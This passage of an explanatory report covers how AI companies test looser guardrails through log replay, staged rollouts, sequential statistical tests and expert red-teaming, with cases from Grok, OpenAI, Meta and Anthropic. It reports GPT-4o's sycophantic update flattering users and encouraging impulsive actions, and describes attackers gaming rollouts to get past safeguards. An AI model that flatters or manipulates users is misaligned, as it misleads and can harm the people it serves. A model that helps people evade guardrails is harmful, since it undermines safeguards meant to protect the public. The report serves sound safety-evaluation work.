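Users might adapt more slowly in a private chatbot than they did on X's public feed. It is also unclear from this case how much of the harm came from weak limits and how much from making editing so easy. A strict guardrail on the same editing button might have prevented most of the harm.

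### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but the company then postponed the change. The new rule would have depended on a second classifier, which predicts whether a person is under 18 based on how they use ChatGPT.

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that this system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 120,000 of every million minors using ChatGPT could have reached the feature, though it is unknown how many would have used it.

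A company can estimate such an error rate before launch by running the age classifier on existing accounts whose owners' ages it knows. But the people in that test have no reason to hide their age. Once access to adult content depends on the prediction, some teenagers would try to look older, and the 12% could rise. A replay of old accounts would also miss minors who joined because of the new feature.

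OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely later that month. Its advisers on wellbeing had also objected to the feature, so the error rate may not have been the deciding factor. Because the company dropped the plan before any release, there is no later measurement to compare with the 12%. Forecasts of harm are generally hard to judge for this reason, since if a company acts on the alarming ones, only the reassuring ones can be checked against real use.

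### Meta's looser moderation in 2025

Meta moderates people's posts rather than a chatbot's answers, but it regularly publishes estimates of how much harmful content its systems miss. In January 2025 it announced that its automated systems would look only for illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism and fraud. It would act on milder violations only after a user reported them. It would also require more confidence before removing anything, in effect raising a threshold. Meta also narrowed its rules on hateful conduct and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States.

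Meta's main published evidence was about false positives. The company said it removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. It didn't publish a forecast of added harm.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate used Meta's enforcement reports to estimate that Meta's changes could leave up an extra 277 million harmful items a year. That is about as many as Meta's systems had been finding without a user report in the affected categories. The estimate is close to a worst-case replay because it assumes that nothing else would lead Meta to remove those items, when some would still come down after users reported them. If Meta was right that 10% to 20% of its removals were mistakes, and the same share applied here, between 28 million and 55 million of the 277 million items were harmless.

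Meta's later figures show much smaller changes, though in a different unit. Meta samples views of content, has reviewers label the content, and reports prevalence, the share of views that went to violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% in the last quarter of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meanwhile, Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half.

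Based on the midpoint of each range, bullying rose by about 15% and violent content by about 38%. That is only one to three more views in every 10,000, but Facebook has so many users that it adds up to a very large number of views. Meta attributed part of the increase to a spike in violating posts in March, and comparing two quarters can't separate the effect of that spike from the effect of the looser rules.

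Prevalence also depends on what the rules ban. When Meta allows a kind of insult that it used to ban, the insult no longer counts as a violation, even if the target finds it just as harmful. The figures are therefore most useful for categories whose definitions stayed the same.

Three advocacy groups critical of the change, UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out, tried to measure the harm by surveying about 7,000 people from groups that are often targets of abuse. About one in six said they had experienced gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms, and 92% were worried about harmful content increasing. People chose whether to take part, and there was no matching survey from before the change, so we can't tell from the survey how much harm the new rules added. It does cover experiences that Meta's narrower definitions might leave out.

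### Could old traffic have predicted the results?

Anthropic could use old traffic to predict the fall in false positives, which was part of the benefit. Its evidence about harm came from known harmful examples, simulated attackers and outside testers.

The Grok figures show that even a worst-case forecast from replayed logs can be too low. According to the New York Times, Grok posted about 300,000 images in the nine days before interest in the trend surged on December 31, and 4.4 million in the nine days after. An analyst who assumed that every earlier image was sexualised would have forecast about 300,000 sexualised images for the next nine days. The newspaper's conservative estimate was 1.8 million. Similarly, the invented assistant's upper limit of 12,098 harmful answers a day holds only while people keep sending 12,000 requests a day in the newly allowed band.

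Meta's experience may be a counterexample. A forecast that counted every automatic removal as added harm was probably too high, because users could still report posts. But the 277 million items can't be compared with the rise of 0.01 percentage points in views, since many of those items might have had hardly any viewers.

None of these cases includes both a published forecast of added harm and a later measurement of the same quantity. Meta came closest, because it used the same kind of sampling before and after the change. If it had also published the prevalence it expected, outsiders could have checked whether a forecast based on old traffic was accurate.

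## When must a staged rollout replace simulation?

A staged rollout applies a looser guardrail to a small share of users first and extends it to more users only while measured harm stays within a set limit. A team needs a staged rollout when the harm depends mainly on how people behave once they can count on an answer, because old logs and regenerated answers can't show that behavior. The team should run one only if it can detect the harm soon, keep it small and reverse it. It can't do any of these when the harm comes from helping someone make a biological weapon, so neither a replay nor a rollout can justify loosening the rule against such help for everyone.

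### What only real users can show

If a grader can judge the harm from the answer, and users would hardly change their behavior in response to the looser guardrail, regeneration is safer than a staged rollout and covers more requests. The lack of outcomes for blocked requests is not enough reason on its own for a rollout.

The case for a staged rollout is stronger when the harm appears only in what people do next, whether in later messages or on someone else's servers. Exploration traffic can capture some of this behavior.

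The strongest reason for a rollout is that it gives users a chance to adapt to the looser rule. A 1% rollout answers about as many requests in the band as the 1% lottery, 120 a day, but they all come from the same 1% of people. Because those people get an answer every time, they can learn that the rule is looser and come to rely on it, which nobody can do under a lottery that blocks 99 requests in 100.

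The team should therefore ask whether adaptation could outweigh the static effect, which is the harm the new rule would add if traffic stayed the same. In the earlier example of the assistant, the static effect was 240 harmful answers a day, and adaptation added another 1,200. For an unannounced move from 0.5 to 0.51, adaptation may be too small to justify a staged rollout.

### When a rollout is acceptable

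The harm has to come to light within days or weeks, or the team will widen the rule before it sees the damage. The worst single answer must also do no more damage than the company could justify risking. Finally, the damage has to be repairable, because the company can restore the old rule but can't recall an answer that somebody has saved.

A looser rule on crude phishing emails might pass, because email providers catch many of them and banks can refund some victims. A looser rule on ransomware probably wouldn't, since one working program can shut down a hospital.

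| What the team expects | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Graders can judge the harm from the answer, and users would hardly respond | Replay with regenerated answers |
| Harm depends on what users do next, but few would change their behaviour | Exploration traffic |
| Adaptation could outweigh the static effect, and harm is quick to detect, limited and reversible | Staged rollout, after a replay |
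| One answer could do severe and irreversible damage | Stricter rule for the public, with expert testing and vetted access |

The team should still run a replay before a rollout. If the regenerated answers show more harm than the company will accept, the team can usually reject the new rule without exposing anyone to it.

### Choosing the groups and the harm measure

Software companies call a small first release a canary test. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes how a streaming company usually runs one. A tiny random group of users gets the new version, and engineers halt the release and restore the old version if the new one performs worse.

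The assistant's team first has to choose the unit of randomisation, which is what it assigns to one rule or the other. Assigning whole accounts instead of single messages stops users from resending a blocked request until it gets through, and lets the team follow each person's behaviour over several weeks. For business customers, the organisation is a better unit, because colleagues share prompts and answers.

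Suppose the team puts a random 1% of accounts on the new rule and tracks another random 1% that stay on the old one. Each group sends about 10,000 requests a day. If users don't adapt to the new rule in the first week, the team should expect about 7 harmful answers that week in the old-rule group and 24 in the new-rule group.

Reviewers have to check both groups with equal care, without knowing which is which. With a 3% false-alarm rate, the newly allowed answers would add about 25 false alarms that week, more than the 17 real harms. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent harm.

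One measure is rarely enough, so the team should track severity and the number of separate people who got harmful help, as well as the total. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) suggests calculating a safe group size for each measure and using the smallest.

### How fast to widen

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes LinkedIn's system for expanding experiments to more users in stages, at a time when the company ran more than 5,000 experiments a year. The possible stages are 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users. The 50% stage is the most informative, because the comparison is most precise when the two groups are equal and as large as possible. The smaller stages exist to limit damage, and *SQR* tells engineers not to wait there for a statistically significant result. It recommends at least a week at 50%, because a shorter test overrepresents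 heavy users.

A guardrail team could use similar stages but hold each one longer.

| Share on the new rule | Length | Harmful answers in that group under the old rule | Under the new rule, before adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 week | 7 | 24 |
| 5% | 2 weeks | 69 | 237 |
| 25% | 2 weeks | 343 | 1,183 |
| 50% | 4 weeks | 1,372 | 4,732 |

The rollout adds about 17 harmful answers if the team stops after the first stage, but almost 4,400 in total if the team notices the problem only at the end of the last stage.

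Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, calculate the size of each stage from a harm budget. The company chooses a budget for the whole rollout and a small probability, δ, of exceeding it. With T stages, it can divide that risk equally by allowing each stage a probability of:

Δ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T)

For δ = 5% and four stages, Δ is about 1.3%. Suppose the assistant's team will tolerate 50 added harmful answers and fears that 5% of the band, rather than 2%, is harmful. A week with 1% of accounts would then add 42 harmful answers on average, with about a 10% chance of exceeding 50. To reduce that chance to 1.3%, the team would have to start with about 0.85% of accounts. After each stage, the method updates its estimate of the harm and recalculates the next group size from the remaining budget.

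The calculation assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which group other users are in. Attackers who share a working prompt violate that assumption.

### Checking the results every day

A team worried about harm will check the counts every day, but an ordinary significance test is valid for only one check. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% with one check, repeated checks make it much higher.

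Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) demonstrated this at Netflix in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. They simulated 100 comparisons between two identical groups and ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, each set to a 5% error rate, falsely detected a difference in 64 and 57 of the comparisons. The paper's sequential test, designed to keep its error rate below 5% no matter how often it is run, detected none.

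Netflix uses sequential tests on new versions of its app. It randomly assigns some users to the new version, keeps a comparison group on the old one, and updates the test as data arrive. The test compares the whole spread of results, so it can detect a rise in very slow video starts even if the average stays the same. It ends when it detects a difference or shows that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developers chose beforehand.

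In one release, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in about 11 seconds. In another, the test detected slower video starts in about 65 seconds. The company's previous tests would have needed 30 minutes or more.

Harmful answers are much rarer than video plays, so a guardrail team needs a test that works with small counts. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, provide one that uses only the group in which each event occurred. If two groups are the same size and the rules are equally harmful, the next harmful answer is equally likely to come from either. Suppose k of the first n harmful answers came from the new-rule group. If every possible split was equally plausible beforehand, the odds that the rules differ are:

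odds = 2ⁿ ÷ [(n + 1) × C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the team stops as soon as the odds reach 20, its chance of ever stopping by mistake is at most one in 20. With 24 harmful answers in one group and 7 in the other, n is 31 and the odds are about 25, so a typical first week would be just enough. If the team reviewed all the remaining traffic as carefully and used it as the comparison group, the same test would typically take about four days.

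The test doesn't require steady traffic. If harmful requests double at weekends, they double in both groups, so the ratio between the groups stays the same. But that ratio can change as users adapt, so an early result may not hold in later weeks.

### Deciding to continue

A 1% stage can quickly expose a bad rule, but it is too small to show that a rule is safe. A looser rule will almost certainly add some harm, so the team mainly needs to know whether the increase stays within its limit. If the limit is a doubling and the true increase is 10%, the same kind of test would need about 115 harmful answers to rule out a doubling. Collecting them would take about eight weeks with two groups of 1% and under two weeks with two groups of 5%.

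LinkedIn's default settings would therefore be dangerous for a guardrail. In the early stages, Xu and colleagues accept up to a 20% chance of passing a change whose risk is too high, but only a 1% chance of holding back an acceptable one. This is tolerable because LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, their algorithm recommends widening the rollout. A guardrail team should accept a greater risk of delay than of harm, and keep the group small while the evidence is unclear.

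The assistant's team could write its stopping rule before the rollout begins. The team would return to the old guardrail after any severe event, after 50 added harmful answers, or as soon as the harm clearly exceeded the limit. It would expand the rollout only after the test had ruled out a doubling of harm. Setting these conditions in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad week once customers have begun to enjoy fewer refusals.

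### Going back, and keeping a group on the old rule

The team should rehearse the rollback before the rollout starts. If half of all accounts are on the new rule and the rollback takes a day, that day adds about 120 harmful answers, even if users don't adapt to the rule. Restoring the old threshold may take minutes, but restoring an old classifier or model can take longer.

A rollback also doesn't restore the old traffic. Attackers who came for the looser rule may stay and try to get past the old rule, and they will have learned which requests the classifier scores between 0.5 and 0.7. The team should keep counting harm in both groups for several weeks after the rollback.

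If the rollout succeeds, the team can keep some accounts on the old rule. LinkedIn sometimes holds back about 5% of users for more than a month to check whether an effect lasts. Under the old rule, 5% of the assistant's accounts would receive about 147 harmful answers a month, compared with 507 for a group of the same size under the new rule. If the count under the new rule keeps rising while the count under the old rule stays flat, people are probably still adapting.

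That can continue for a long time. *Displacing big data* describes how criminals adapted to systems that detect fraud, spam and other abuse, and calls the contest a "Red Queen's race", in which defenders must keep running to stay in place. A good result from the first month doesn't show that the rule will still be safe a year later.

### Why a small group can look too safe

Attackers may not notice, or bother to exploit, a rule that applies to 1% of accounts. The earlier model of entry shows how badly this can mislead a team. It had 10,000 potential attackers, and the new rule raised the chance that an attempt succeeds from 5% to 25%. If attackers can't tell which rule their account has, putting 1% of accounts on the new one raises their overall chance to only 5.2%:

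0.01 × 25% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.2%

That attracts 520 people instead of 500. A quarter of the attempts in the team's new-rule group succeed, and the team projects that result to all accounts.

| Share of accounts on the new rule | People who try | Successes projected for a full launch |
|---|---|---|
| None (replay) | 500 | 125 |
| 1% | 520 | 130 |
| 10% | 700 | 175 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 375 |
| All | 2,500 | 625 |

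A rollout to a 1% group has almost exactly the same error as the replay. Even with a large sample, accurate labels and a valid sequential test, the team could predict only about a fifth of the true number of successes.

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, found signs of a similar bias at the gaming company Roblox. They define it as:

bias = effect measured with a share ρ of users − effect of a full launch

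Roblox changed the format of the thumbnails that advertise games and other content. Tests on small groups found no significant benefit, but analyses after the launch consistently found one. The researchers suggest that creators redesigned their thumbnails only once the new format was in general use. Changes to the ranking algorithm also did better after launch than in tests. Comparisons before and after a launch can reflect other causes, and the paper doesn't give the size of the gains, so this evidence is only suggestive.

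Small tests at Roblox seemed to understate a benefit. After the full launch of a looser guardrail, the people who put in extra effort may be attackers, so small tests would understate the harm.

Zheng and Zhao recommend comparing the effect at several shares, including 50%. In the entry model, projected successes rise in a straight line with the share, so a team that measured 175 at 10% and 375 at 50% could extend the line to 625 at 100%. Real attackers may respond less smoothly. For example, they might ignore the new rule until a guide to exploiting it appears on a forum, then arrive within a day. The team also has to hold each stage long enough for people to discover the change, or it will mistake a slow response for no response.

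### When attackers move between groups

If attackers notice the rollout, they may move into the looser group. Suppose 1% of the assistant's accounts are on the new rule, and their owners would normally get 3.4 harmful answers a day between them. Attackers in the other 99% get about 97 a day. If they obtain 5% of those through accounts in the looser group, that group's total rises to about 8.2 a day. Multiplying by 100 gives a forecast of about 820 harmful answers a day for a full launch, compared with a static total of 338.

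In this case the rollout overstates the harm, because attackers move to the group with the looser rule, which they couldn't do if everyone had the same rule. Their move also lowers harm in the old-rule group, which widens the gap between the two groups further. *Multiple Randomization Designs* (Bajari, Burdick and colleagues, 2021) explains how spillovers like this can invalidate a simple comparison of averages. The problem also affects methods with formal safety guarantees. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) can use past experiments to choose a rule while limiting damage to several outcomes at once, but it assumes that earlier decisions don't affect which cases arrive later.

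Criminologists face a similar problem when police patrol some streets more heavily. *Finite-Sample Valid Randomization Tests for Monotone Spillover Effects* (2025) uses data from an experiment on 37,055 street segments in Medellín, Colombia. Researchers randomly chose 384 crime hotspots for a 50–80% increase in patrol time over six months. If offenders moved to nearby streets, a comparison of patrolled and unpatrolled streets would exaggerate the benefit. The paper therefore tests whether streets had more crime when the streets near them had extra patrols.

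A guardrail team could do something similar by treating accounts as neighbours if they share a device, a payment card or an unusual prompt. If harm drops among old-rule accounts that have neighbours in the looser group, attackers are probably moving to the accounts with the looser rule.

Cheap accounts make it much easier to get into the rollout group. Someone who opens 300 accounts has a 95% chance of getting at least one into a 1% group. The team can prevent this by admitting only accounts that existed before the rollout began. But then it can't measure how many new people the looser rule would attract, so it needs a later stage that includes new accounts, perhaps only those with a verified phone number or payment card.

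Another remedy is to assign whole regions to one rule. If everyone in a country gets the looser rule, local users can hear about it from each other and respond much as they would after a full launch. The team can compare the change in harm there with the change in similar countries that kept the old rule. But few countries are suitable, so an unrelated crime wave in one could dominate the result. Attackers can also disguise their location, and forums about bypassing guardrails have members worldwide. Regional rollouts are therefore better for measuring changes among ordinary users than among skilled attackers.

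### When harm arrives late

Suppose reviewers find half of the harmful answers immediately, and the rest appear only in abuse reports ten days later. At the end of the first week, the team would know of about 12 harmful answers in the new-rule group and 3 or 4 in the other group. The odds from the sequential test would be below 5 instead of about 25, and a team that widens the rollout by default would expand it to 5% of accounts.

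The team can fix this by waiting for harm to surface before comparing the groups. After a week at 1%, it could keep the share at 1% for another ten days, then count all the harm traced to the first week's answers. It should use the same cut-off for both groups. The extra ten days at 1% would add about 24 harmful answers, compared with 120 at 5%.

Waiting works only if the team has some idea of the delay. Investigators may take months to connect a stolen database to an assistant's answer, and they probably never discover most such connections. For harms like this, the team needs an earlier warning sign, such as users asking for working attack code against a named target. If no warning sign is reliable, the team can't detect the harm soon, so a rollout can't show that the rule is safe.

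### OpenAI's sycophantic update

A staged release can also fail because the company measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. This was a change to the model rather than to a guardrail, but OpenAI used the same kinds of evidence to make its decision. The update made the model sycophantic, which then flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

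According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's offline tests generally looked good before the launch. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. It judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to trust the positive results. None of its tests before launch specifically measured sycophancy.

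The full rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test with the same measures probably wouldn't have helped. People often like flattery, so the ratings could improve as the behaviour got worse. OpenAI also thinks training on those ratings helped cause the problem, so the A/B test had the same weakness as the training. A replay with a good grader for sycophancy might have caught the problem that the A/B test missed.

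Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' impressions. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and promised to block a launch over worrying behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add an optional early testing stage for users who want to give feedback. These volunteers can describe problems that a rating doesn't capture, but they may differ from the users most at risk.

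The speed of the release mattered too. OpenAI went from a small test to all users in about a day, and recognised the problem two days later. If it had stopped at 5% of users for a week, far fewer people would have used the model, though the warning signs would also have been harder to detect. User satisfaction would be an equally poor measure of safety for the assistant's team, because attackers would probably like a looser rule.

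### When neither replay nor rollout is enough

Suppose one request in ten million in the assistant's band would lead to a catastrophe. A month with 1% of accounts on the new rule covers 3,600 such requests, so the rollout has about a 0.04% chance of revealing the danger. Nearly every rollout would look clean, whether or not the rule was safe. After a full launch, the band would produce 4.4 million requests a year, with a 35% chance of at least one catastrophe. Replaying a month's blocked requests covers 100 times as many requests as the rollout, but that is still too few to reliably reveal the danger.

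In expert adversarial testing, the company pays specialists to look for a way past the guardrail instead of waiting for a rare attacker to appear in a random sample. The specialists can spend weeks on a single dangerous task, adjust to every refusal and judge whether the answer would work, without giving it to someone who intends to use it. If they succeed, the company has a good reason to keep the stricter rule, even if no attacker has tried the same approach.

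If the testers fail, the company learns less, because real attackers may have more time, better tools or an idea the testers missed. Testing doesn't show how often harm would occur, so it's best used to decide whether a disaster is plausible.

Keeping the stricter rule hinders legitimate users, so companies give vetted people looser access. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies the identity of security professionals. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an April expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work. Because this version is riskier, the company first released it to a limited group of vetted security firms, organisations and researchers.

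OpenAI later listed three levels in the programme for GPT-5.5, an earlier model: standard safeguards for general use, more precise ones for verified defenders, and a specialised version for authorised attacks on a client's own systems. The last level required stronger verification and extra account controls. A company can use levels like these as stages, widening access only as far as its evidence supports.

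Vetting gives people something to lose, but it doesn't replace monitoring, since a criminal can steal a verified account and an employee can misuse one. OpenAI warns that it may restrict access to its more permissive models where it can't see how customers use them, for example if it stores none of their data or they reach the model through another company's platform. A rollout under those conditions would record no harms, whether or not any occurred.

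As with a lottery limited to vetted users, the results don't carry over to the public. To loosen the rule for everyone, the company still needs separate evidence about the other users.

For biology, the loosening may therefore stop at vetted users. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, it named trusted access as the way to open up professional research and drug development. It has since worked with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to its Mythos models, and reports that the first participants have enrolled. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls before giving them a less restricted service.
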